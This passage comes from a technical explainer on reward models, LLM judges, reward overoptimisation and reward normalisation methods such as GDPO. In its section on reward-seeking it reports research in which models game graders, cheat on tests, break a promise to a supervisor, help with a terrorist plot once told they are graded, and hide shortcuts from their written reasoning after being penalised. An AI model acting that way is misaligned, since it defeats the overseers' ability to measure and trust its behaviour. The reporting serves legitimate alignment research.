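| RubricRM, 9 billion parameters | 72.0% | 74.1% | 84.5% |

For the last column, three experts labelled the pairs again, and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed with the original label. Every scorer gains about ten points, so some of the apparent errors in the middle column were close calls or bad labels, as with the noisy click data. The ranking of the scorers also depends on the test, since HPSv3 beats GPT-5.4 on one and loses to it on the other.

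Reward models also learn biases from their training data. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five on school maths problems, pairing a wrong answer with a correct one that was either short or padded. The oldest model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models gave padded answers lower scores, probably because their developers had overcorrected for the preference for length.

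All five models preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer beginning "I'm not entirely sure". Adding such a phrase to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. This bias is a problem when a model scores ads, because false promises in advertising usually sound confident. Such a model would probably favour Ad A, particularly if it saw the ad without the product page.

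Pooling many people's choices also averages their tastes. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested how well existing models could predict what a particular user would prefer, and none scored above 76% in any domain.

### Language models that grade against a rubric

With a rubric, the developer writes down what a good output must do and a language model, usually called the judge, checks it. In the version that *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes, the judge reads the request, the output and one criterion, and answers true or false. Each criterion has a weight, and the output earns that weight if the answer is true. Kan and colleagues have their scorer give 0 to 4 points on each criterion instead, and then compute:

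S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The s values are the points and the w values are weights that add up to 1. A criterion such as "every claim appears on the product page" could catch both of ad A's false promises if the judge can read the page.

Using a model as the judge costs much less than human annotation. In *Autorubric* (2026), judging cost roughly $12 for 50 training steps, in a run with about 320 prompts and an average of seven criteria per prompt. At Mikhailov and colleagues' rates, $12 would pay a person to compare two pairs of answers.

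It is hard to know when to trust a model's judgement of quality. Pan and colleagues collected 3,486 decisions on whether a text met a single criterion, excluding those on which four strong models had agreed from the start. GPT-4o scored 84% on the easier cases, with "met" and "not met" weighted equally. On the harder ones it scored 56%, against 50% for guessing, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about the same. OpenAI's o3 scored 85% on the hard cases, but that is probably too high because o3 was one of the two models that settled the reference answers for them. People who checked a sample of the reference answers agreed with 85% of them.

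Models that judge images do fairly well on simple questions. In *MDMR-Bench* (2026), three commercial models agreed with the majority of five human annotators on about 85% of 5,924 yes-or-no decisions. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, given the mix of yes and no answers. The best of the three has a reported kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.64. This implies that chance alone would produce about 59% agreement.

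AI judges have more trouble with visual flaws. *ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with three human raters. When ranking images by relevance and visual appeal, the model agreed with the raters about as well as they agreed with each other, but it was too lenient about flaws such as unreadable text. An ad with a garbled price might therefore still get a good score.

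The form of the question also affects how well a model judges quality. In *GenArena* (2026), an open model with 8 billion parameters agreed with people on 49.1% of image pairs when it scored each image separately, and on 60.5% when it saw both and picked one. Most training methods need a score for each output, so separate scoring is often more convenient, even though it was less accurate here.

### What judges reward by mistake

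Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve judges, most released in 2024 and 2025, and found several consistent biases, including a preference for longer answers. Judges chose the longer of two answers 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people. The gap was negligible when the answers had similar lengths, but on overall quality it grew to 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long. Some of this preference may be reasonable, since a longer answer can contain more useful material. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) found that people also preferred longer responses in spoken dialogue, but judges preferred them more strongly.

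The order of the answers also affected the verdicts. When the researchers swapped the two answers, the judges still chose whichever came first in 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second in 4.2%. In nine of the twelve pairings of a judge with a related model, the judge preferred the related model's answers by 5 to 11 points. A developer who trains a model on the verdicts of a judge from the same family may partly be rewarding the model for resembling the judge.

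Models that judge answers can also mistake detail for correctness. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested models that judge answers to questions about pictures. The models picked the correct answer more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of the pairs of answers. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance.

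Using several judges helps less than one might hope. When one of Mikhailov and colleagues' five best judges was wrong about a comparison, another was also wrong 69% of the time, and a majority vote did slightly worse than the best single judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with each of five judges and got noticeably different results. A plain average of the judges' scores did not beat the best judge. Giving more weight to confident judges and leaving out the outputs on which the judges disagreed most worked better.

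Asking a judge for reasons is not a reliable check, because the explanation usually supports the verdict even when it is wrong. In 87% of the cases where the verdict was wrong, people who read only the judge's written explanation could identify which verdict it supported.

### Fluent but false

Quality involves several criteria, which can conflict. In 10.2% of Mikhailov and colleagues' answer pairs, the annotator preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on another. Combining the criteria into a single score means resolving such conflicts. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a valid proof and an invented argument can receive the same score.

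The kettle ads show how this happens. Suppose a judge with access to the product page grades both of them accurately from 0 to 4 on four criteria with equal weights:

| Criterion | Weight | Ad A | Ad B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.25 | 4 | 2 |
| Relevance | 0.25 | 4 | 3 |
| Appeal | 0.25 | 4 | 2 |
| Truth | 0.25 | 0 | 4 |
| Weighted total | | 3.00 | 2.75 |

Ad A gets the higher total score despite earning no points for truth. If these were the only two ads in a GRPO group, ad A's advantage would be +1 and ad B's −1, so training would make the false ad more likely. The problem is the weights, since the judge scored both ads correctly. For ad B to score higher, truth would need a weight above about 0.29, with the rest shared equally among the other criteria.

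Adding criteria can make a rubric worse. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), from Meta, reports that rubrics written by language models often repeat criteria and leave others out. If this rubric also included "reads naturally", with the same grades as fluency and all five weights equal, the totals would be 3.2 and 2.6. The gap would more than double, although the new criterion adds no information about either ad.

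Averaging over many outputs hides rare faults in a similar way. Suppose one model writes 1,000 ads, of which 990 are true and score 3.6 each, while ten contain a false guarantee and score 3.0 each. Its average is 3.594, so it ranks above a second model whose ads are all true and all score 3.59.

The same problem affects tests of the scorers themselves. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators saw no difference in safety between the two answers in 94.6% of pairs. A scorer that called every pair a tie would agree with them 94.6% of the time but miss every case where one answer was more harmful. On a measure that weights each possible verdict equally, only four of the twelve judges beat this scorer on safety.

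## How training on an imperfect score lowers quality

A scorer that is nearly always right when tested on ordinary outputs can still lower quality, because fine-tuning shifts the model toward outputs that score high. An output can score high because it is good or because the scorer overrates it, and the training algorithm uses only the score, so it makes both kinds more likely. Early in training, most high-scoring outputs are good, so quality improves. But the most overrated outputs have the highest scores, so their probability grows fastest and they eventually replace the good ones.

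Suppose an ad model writes three kinds of ad. Plain ads have a true quality of 0 and a score of 0. Accurate, specific ads have a quality of 1 and a score of 1. Ads with a false promise have a quality of −1, but the scorer gives them 2. The reference model writes a false promise only 1% of the time. The formula in the first section, π₀ · exp(r/β), gives the best model for each KL price β:

| β | Plain | Accurate and specific | False promise | Average score | Average true quality |
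|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 45% | 50% | 5% | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 28% | 61% | 11% | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 12% | 62% | 26% | 1.14 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 2% | 34% | 64% | 1.63 | −0.30 |

The score rises in every row, but quality peaks at about β = 0.6 and then falls sharply. False promises become more common from the start, even while average quality is still improving.

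### Which errors do harm

An error that is the same for every output doesn't change the trained model. If the scorer above gave every ad three extra points, each ad's weight would be multiplied by the same factor, exp(3/β), which cancels when the probabilities are made to add up to 1. Wahi (2026) makes the same point in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* about best-of-n, which draws n outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one without changing the model's weights. Adding a constant to every score never changes which output has the highest score. The constant can also differ between prompts. Overrating all pizza ads equally has no effect on the trained model, because training compares pizza ads only with other pizza ads.

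The harm comes from errors linked to particular features of the output, such as length, confidence or the word "free". For the best model at each β there is an exact rule. As 1/β increases, average quality changes at a rate of:

Cov(quality, score) = Var(quality) + Cov(quality, error)

Here Var is the variance and Cov the covariance over the current model's outputs, and the error is the score minus the true quality. The variance is never negative and a constant error has zero covariance with anything, so a constant error cannot make quality fall. Quality falls once the overrated outputs are bad enough and common enough for the last term to outweigh the variance. In the table, the total is 0.18 for the reference model, about zero at β = 0.6 and −0.31 at β = 0.4. The scorer stays the same and only the mix of ads changes, so a good result on the reference model's outputs is weak evidence of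 how well a scorer will work in training.

Long training isn't always necessary either. Wahi points out that a small change can be enough if the overrated behaviour is already close to what the model does. In one case from Wahi's earlier work, revising the prompt without changing the model's weights raised the share of outputs whose stated reasons satisfied a judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt included the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

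### The rise and fall, measured

People had noticed this effect many times before anyone measured it carefully, because tracking true quality through a whole training run takes a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, marking the higher-scoring output in each pair as the better one. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They optimised a language model against one proxy at a time, with PPO or best-of-n, and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score.

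The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. To describe the curve, they measured how far the model had moved from its starting point as d, the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

R is the gain in the average gold score since the start. The constant a reflects how much early movement improves that score, and b reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Both constants depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of data used to train it.

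With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the best-of-n formula gives a gain of 0.9 at d = 1 and 2.1 at d = 3. The gain peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, where the slope 1 − 0.2d is zero. It falls to 2.1 at d = 7 and zero at d = 10, and beyond that the model is worse than when it started. These numbers are for illustration. The KL divergence of best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching d = 5 would take roughly 200 billion drafts per prompt. The largest n in the experiments was 60,000, which gives a d of about 3.2. With a = 1, the gain peaks within that range only if b is above about 0.16. Gao and colleagues had chosen the formula using data up to n = 1,000, so its match with the results at n = 60,000 was a real prediction.

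For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, it peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7 and disappears by d = 7.4. The decline is gentler than for best-of-n, whose gain disappears at twice the peak distance. The formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

PPO also moves much further from the original model than best-of-n does for the same improvement. A KL divergence of 10 may therefore be far too much for best-of-n but modest for PPO, and a KL limit tuned on best-of-n doesn't carry over to PPO.

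Larger proxies had a smaller b. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The improvement came from quadrupling the amount of data, since going over the same data four times made no difference. A larger language model gained less from training because it started out better, and it peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one. That is mildly reassuring, but only two sizes were compared, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, both small by current standards. Gao and colleagues warned that more capable systems might actively manipulate the scorer, and that their formulas could then stop holding.

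### Why the curve turns down

Random noise is the obvious suspect, and it turns out to be mostly innocent. Suppose the score is the true quality X plus an error Z that has nothing to do with X. If both follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of an output with score s is:

E[X | s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the error has the same variance as quality, an ad that scores two points above average is one point better on average. If the error has three times the variance of quality, the ad is half a point better. Noise wastes effort, but expected quality still rises with the score, so noise can't produce a peak in quality. Much the same holds if the error is small and bounded.

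Gao and colleagues did see a peak, so they looked for another cause and mostly blamed outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, longer answers may well be better among ordinary answers, but a reward model that learns this will keep rewarding length in answers far longer than any in its data, where more words no longer help. AdLlama's shift to irrelevant and repetitive ads could have a similar cause, although Meta's researchers blamed the reward model's mistakes only in general terms.

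The experiment treated the gold model as the truth by design, so it leaves out errors in human labels, which can be wrong about what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand trained on human feedback that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. This problem is worse with click data, since even a perfect click predictor would reward a false offer that people click on.

Training without a reward model doesn't prevent quality from peaking and then falling. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and related methods, and measured true quality by having GPT-4 compare the models' answers with existing ones. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for length, an obvious possible cause, changed the relation between KL divergence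 and win rate but didn't stop the overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. For Alibaba's title writer, which uses DPO, better pairs and weights can therefore postpone the peak but don't guarantee that quality will never fall.

### How much training the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more data helps, but they couldn't find a clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly like:

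√( min( log M, K ) )

M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs and carry no information about any others, so training can do no better than find the best of those outputs. If quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of N outputs lies at most about σ√(2 log N) above the average. Since N is at most 2M, this ceiling depends on log M. The KL limit K gives a separate ceiling of σ√(2K). The lower ceiling limits the improvement, so K should grow with log M. A smaller K wastes some of the data, while a larger K can't improve quality further and, with a real reward model, risks lowering it.

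With an ideal scorer, training too hard would make quality level off, not decline. The ideal scorer in the proof gives each output its expected quality given the comparisons, so an output it has no information about gets an average score. Quality declines in practice because real reward models often give unfamiliar outputs very high scores.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found the highest gold score that each could reach. For the smallest proxy, √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M was slightly ahead of √(log M) when the researchers added noise that flipped a third of the labels, but √(log M) was clearly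 better for the larger proxies. The results seem to be good evidence that returns to data diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the square root.

If product titles behave like this model, going from 50,000 pairs to 500,000, as Alibaba did, would raise the KL budget by about a fifth and the achievable gain by about 10%. That assumption is very uncertain, but the estimate suggests that Alibaba's better titles did more for its results than the extra pairs. The test is also limited as a guide to practice because a model produced all the labels, and because Aouad and colleagues picked or reweighted outputs the generator had already written instead of fine-tuning it.

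### Curves with other shapes

Wahi describes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of systems that select outputs by an imperfect score without retraining. Depending on the conditions, true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

Quality can fall from the start if the overrated outputs are already common. It is more surprising that quality can then recover, but this happens even in a small example. Suppose 60% of a model's ads are plain, with a score and a quality of 0. Another 39% are gaudy, with a score of 1 and a quality of −1, and the last 1% are excellent, with a score of 2 and a quality of 1. A single draft has an average quality of −0.38. Choosing the best-scoring of four drafts lowers the average to −0.79, because the winner is usually gaudy. Choosing the best-scoring of 200 drafts raises it to +0.73, because they usually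 include an excellent ad.

A developer who tried four drafts and gave up would have been wrong, as would one who saw early gains and assumed they would continue. Measuring true quality at a few different amounts of training is more useful than assuming the shape of the curve.

### What the usual remedies can do

The KL penalty is the standard protection, but it did surprisingly little in Gao and colleagues' experiments. They ran PPO with penalties of various strengths and found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the model stop sooner on the same curve. It also raised the proxy score at any given distance without raising the gold score, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend on their training settings, but it fits the penalty's design, which penalizes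 movement in every direction alike.

A KL penalty can fail altogether if the scorer's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. Let p(t) be the chance that the reference model writes an output with an error larger than t. Suppose a second model matches the reference model, except that it draws a small extra share ε of its outputs from those with errors larger than t. Its KL divergence from the reference model is at most ε · log(1/p(t)), and its average score is higher by about ε · t. The average score therefore rises by at least about t / log(1/p(t)) per unit of KL.

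- With normal errors, log(1/p(t)) grows like t², so hunting for ever larger errors stops paying.
- With a heavy tail such as p(t) = 1/t², log(1/p(t)) is only 2·log t, so larger errors pay better and better, without limit.

For t = 1,000 in the heavy-tailed case, the reference model writes such an output once in a million. Writing them once in a thousand gives a KL of at most 0.014 and adds a point to the average score. For t = 1,000,000, writing them once in 100,000 gives a KL of 0.0003 and adds ten points. The average score rises with almost no penalty, but the other 99.999% of outputs are no better than before. This doesn't contradict the result on random noise, which assumes normal or bounded errors. A real reward model wouldn't give a score of a million, and capping the reward removes the worst of the problem. But if a few drafts out of many thousands score far above the rest, a developer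 should read them before trusting the penalty.

Early stopping has much the same effect as the penalty and is simpler, but it needs some measure of true quality to show where quality peaks. It also gives up any gains a better scorer would have allowed. In the table at the start of this section, the best place to stop is near β = 0.6, where average quality is highest. At that point, 11% of the ads contain a false promise, up from 1%, and a regulator would still object to them.

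Developers can look for the point where further training starts to lower quality with a held-out reward model, trained on different data and not used to train the generator, as Meta did for AdLlama. This check misses mistakes that both reward models make.

Ensembles, which combine several reward models, have the same limit. If the shared error and the individual errors are equally large, the average of five models still has 60% of a single model's error variance, and no number of models brings it below 50%. The best AI judges in Mikhailov and colleagues' tests were usually wrong about the same comparisons, which gives some idea of how large the shared error can be. A more cautious ensemble subtracts a penalty where its members disagree. This lowers the scores of unfamiliar outputs, much as the ideal scorer in Aouad and colleagues' proof would. In reviewing earlier research, Aouad and colleagues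 credit ensembles and similar cautious methods with reducing the damage. Eisenstein and colleagues, whose paper they cite, state in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking.

In theory, the most promising remedy is to keep collecting labels on the model's latest outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if each new reward model restarts the curve. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, four rounds that each stop at d = 2.7 gain 5.4 in total, while a single run over the same total distance against one reward model ends 2.1 below the starting point. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in each round and that the distances add up, and it must fail for very short rounds. Baidu's *Interactor* applies the same idea by updating its click predictor every day.

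### When a model learns what its grader wants

The model described so far has no information about the scorer. It writes "free" more often because outputs containing "free" scored higher. A capable language model can also learn how its outputs are scored, and training may then favour working out what the grader rewards and producing it.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues asked a model from late in a training run for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of data indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

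They call this behaviour reward-seeking and distinguish it from reward hacking. A model that always skips difficult software tests is reward hacking, but it may do so from habit, without considering a grader. A reward-seeker may behave well as long as it believes good behaviour earns reward. Behaviour alone therefore won't identify a reward-seeker, and reading the model's reasoning isn't reliable either, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down.

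Højmark and colleagues changed the belief instead. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on invented articles and textbooks describing a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python. The same documents described another authority that wanted for-loops, the longer way. Depending on the test, this was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. A second copy read the reverse. Then both copies wrote code:

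grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them) − (rate when the grader wants for-loops)

A model that follows the grader has a large positive gap, and one that follows the other authority has a negative gap. The opposed preferences matter because a model told only that its grader likes comprehensions might assume the user likes them too.

The researchers applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single training run without safety training. The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gaps stayed small, so the model wasn't simply becoming more obedient. The same happened in a test of honesty, where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that the task required. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it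 believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the job, while the early version's behaviour depended on this much less.

As a check, they tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. Its gap was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. A second model trained to cheat, Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which matched Redwood's view that it had not learned the cheating as deeply.

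The effect seen in o3 doesn't appear in every model trained with reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a LessWrong post, repeated the test on Olmo 3, whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning. It did not find the effect, though it was only one person's course project.

Explanations of why one training run produces reward-seeking and another doesn't are still mostly theoretical. They start from the covariance rule described earlier in this section, which applies to any trait, not only quality. A trait that goes together with high reward becomes more common, whether or not it causes the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested a version of this rule, the Price equation from evolutionary biology, on a model learning school mathematics with GRPO. The researchers tracked features inside the network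 over 20 training steps. A feature's early correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which the feature changed, but not reliably with the size of the change. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It aims to measure which training pressures make a trait spread, so that developers can remove those pressures and not only penalize the trait.

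Varied training may be one pressure toward reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* illustrates this with a toy mathematical model. A trick that fools one scorer is useless elsewhere, but working out what the grader wants helps on almost every task, so sufficiently varied training can make that habit dominant even if it was very rare at first. By that logic, an ad-writing model trained on a single click predictor is unlikely to be a reward-seeker, and its false promises probably have a simpler cause. A general assistant trained on thousands of different graded tasks is more likely to become one.

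Such a habit may also be limited to graded work. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks it could find. The model cheated enthusiastically on tests, but like an ordinary version, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It agreed to help when the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a grader in plain view. Because a test is a graded task, its scores may not describe how the model behaves when nobody is scoring it.

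The newest models cheat less, at least on tests designed to elicit cheating. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from a 25-scenario benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, while models from several other developers cheated at least 10% of the time. Gray Swan argues that even a low rate adds up, because agents encounter opportunities to cheat many times a day.

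A penalty for the cheating that a developer can see is another imperfect score. Google reported in October 2026 that when a training run accidentally penalised shortcuts that appeared in a model's written reasoning, the model mentioned fewer shortcuts and took more without mentioning them.

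## Adding signals together: weights, scales and normalisation

A developer who wants to train on both clicks and accuracy usually combines them in a weighted sum, like the criteria of a rubric:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

How much each signal counts depends on how widely it varies and how easy it is to raise, as well as on its weight.

### The best model for a weighted sum

The first section gave the best model for a single reward under a KL penalty. With the weighted sum as the reward, it is:

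π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( (w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π₀ · exp(weighted reward / β) over all possible outputs, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

*Learning When to Think* (2026), a paper on training models to reason at length only when it helps, gives the derivation. Take the objective for one prompt, add the condition that the probabilities sum to 1, and find the point where a small change to any output's probability gains nothing. At that point, every output satisfies:

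r − β · ( log(π/π₀) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Here λ is a constant, the same for every output, that enforces the condition. Solving for π gives the formula. As *EXACT* (2026) notes, the KL penalty makes the objective strictly concave, so only one model satisfies the formula.

In the earlier example of two kettle ads, ad A promises a lifetime guarantee that the product page doesn't support, and ad B gives the facts. Here, the reference model writes each ad half the time and β is 0.2. The developer starts with scores for clicks and fluency, each weighted 0.5, and later adds an accuracy score, also weighted 0.5.

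| | Clicks | Fluency | Accuracy | Share with two signals | Share with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 73% | 18% |
| Ad B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 | 27% | 82% |

On clicks and fluency, ad A's weighted total is 0.85 and ad B's is 0.65. The gap of 0.2 multiplies ad A's odds by exp(0.2/0.2), or about 2.7. Adding accuracy divides those odds by exp(0.5/0.2), or about 12. Each signal multiplies the odds by its own factor, so a new signal can reverse the choice even though the old weights and the effect of clicks are unchanged. If both ads had been equally accurate, adding accuracy would not have changed the odds.

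Only the size of the weights relative to β matters. A developer might lower each of the three weights to 1/3 so that they add up to 1. This has the same effect as raising β from 0.2 to 0.3, and ad A's share would be 27% instead of 18%.

Real training only approximates this model. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that PPO and GRPO optimise stand-ins for the objective. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, analyse updates that are penalised only for moving away from the current model, so the formula applies again at every step. With clicks and fluency alone, ad A's odds would rise 2.7-fold per step and its share would pass 99% after five steps, whereas a fixed reference model would keep it at 73%.

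### What no weighting can choose

Suppose three ad models score (1.0, 0.2), (0.2, 1.0) and (0.55, 0.55) on clicks and accuracy. With weights w on clicks and 1 − w on accuracy, their totals are 0.2 + 0.8w, 1 − 0.8w and 0.55. The first two totals are both 0.6 when w is 0.5, and any other w raises one of them above 0.6. The third model therefore never has the highest total, even though neither of the others beats it on both signals.

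This matters less if the developer cares only about averages. Using the first model for half of the requests and the second for the other half gives an average of (0.6, 0.6), which beats the third model on both signals. A single language model could in principle do the same, since it already draws its outputs at random. Any mixture of two possible models is itself a possible model, so the set of achievable averages is convex. For each point on the Pareto front, there is therefore some weighting under which no other achievable point scores higher.

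A real network may not be able to represent the right mixture, and even if it can, training may not find it. Lu and Jiang note that the existing guarantees for weighted sums rely on strong assumptions, including a good deal of randomness in the model. The mixture may also be unacceptable because half of its ads have an accuracy of only 0.2, and an advertiser who receives one gets no benefit from the accurate ads other advertisers receive.

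A developer who wants the third model can rank models by their largest shortfall instead of their total. With a target of 1 on both signals, the largest shortfalls are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.45, so the third model ranks first. This is called Tchebycheff scalarisation, and Lu and Jiang tested a smoothed version of it, among other methods, on language models.

### Signals with different spreads

A weighted sum also assumes that the signals are on comparable scales. If predicted click rates in a group of ads differ by about 0.002 and rubric scores differ by about 1, the click rate has almost no influence on the sum when the weights are equal.

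Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how large this effect is in GRPO, which adds the rewards first and then normalises the total within each group. When the signals are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between one signal and the advantage is:

correlation = (standard deviation of the signal) / (standard deviation of the total)

One simulation added two uncorrelated signals with standard deviations of 1 and 5. The total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1, so its correlation with the first signal is about 0.2 and with the second about 0.98. Training on this total would mostly optimise the second signal. If GRPO normalises each signal separately before adding them, both correlations are 0.71.

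They also trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability score varied more within each group than the accuracy score. Under ordinary GRPO, a model based on Llama 3.2 learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one example it answered with a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. Its average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A separate AI judge preferred its translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the model trained with separate normalisation.

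Two other models trained with ordinary GRPO did beat their starting points on Japanese, with win rates of 66.0% and 53.0%, but separate normalisation raised those to 76.8% and 88.8%. A developer could correct the scales by hand, but the spread of each signal differs between prompts and changes as the model learns.

### GDPO: normalising each signal first

NVIDIA's *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, January 2026) uses the same idea and adds a second normalisation. GDPO first applies GRPO's formula to each signal k separately, which gives an advantage Aₖ. It then normalises the weighted sum w₁A₁ + … + wₙAₙ across the whole batch of prompts, which stops the updates from growing as the developer adds signals.

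The GDPO paper's main example has two outputs per prompt and two signals, each worth 0 or 1. For one prompt the outputs have totals of 0 and 1, and for another they have totals of 0 and 2. Ordinary GRPO gives the two outputs advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases, so an output that meets both criteria gets no more credit than one that meets only one. (These figures use the sample standard deviation. The version in the first section would give −1 and 1.) GDPO gives more credit for meeting both, because the better output for the second prompt earns 0.71 on each signal, for a total of 1.41.

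*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training image captioners, proves that once an algorithm has added the rewards, it cannot distinguish outputs that reach the same total in different ways. Whether this is a fault depends on how the developer values each signal. A developer who believes that one point of accuracy is worth one point of clicks should want equal totals to count equally.

GDPO doesn't always separate them either. Liu and colleagues give a case in which three outputs each meet exactly one of two criteria, and state that GDPO would assign them non-zero advantages. Each criterion produces non-zero advantages, but the two sets are exact opposites, so they cancel when the criteria have equal weights.

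Separate normalisation also gives more weight to whichever result is rare. In a group of 16 outputs, passes and failures differ by about 2 points of advantage on a criterion that eight outputs pass, and by about 4 on one that 15 pass. A signal that the model has nearly mastered can therefore still produce large updates. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) adds a factor to each signal that depends on how close it is to saturation, and its method is the same as GDPO when that factor is switched off. The paper also finds that, with a single signal, if only a quarter of the prompts produce any variation in reward, the batch step doubles the advantages on those prompts.

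Trivial differences, which ordinary GRPO already magnifies, are another danger. Suppose four ads have predicted click rates of 2.00%, 2.01%, 2.01% and 2.02%, and only the last one makes a false claim. With equal weights and accuracy scored 0 or 1, separate normalisation gives:

| Ad | Clicks | Accuracy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00%, accurate | −1.41 | 0.58 | −0.84 |
| 2.01%, accurate | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
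| 2.01%, accurate | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2.02%, false claim | 1.41 | −1.73 | −0.32 |

The false ad ranks above an honest one because of a difference of 0.02 percentage points, far less than any click predictor can measure reliably. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that, other things being equal, the minimum error in a prompt's update grows fourfold when the spread of its rewards halves. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) used a reward model trained on comparisons and found that leaving out the division by the standard deviation improved both quality and variety. That experiment normalised one reward, but the argument is stronger when each signal is divided by its own standard deviation.

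*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) subtracts each signal's own mean but divides all the signals by one common number. This preserves their relative sizes and avoids magnifying tiny differences, but the developer must still choose sensible scales beforehand.

### GDPO's experiments

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with ordinary GRPO on three tasks, using models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

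The first task was tool calling, in which a model has to request the right function with the right inputs. One reward, worth 0 or 1, checked the format of the answer, and another, from −3 to 3, checked whether the calls were correct. Each figure is an average over five training runs:

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
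| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
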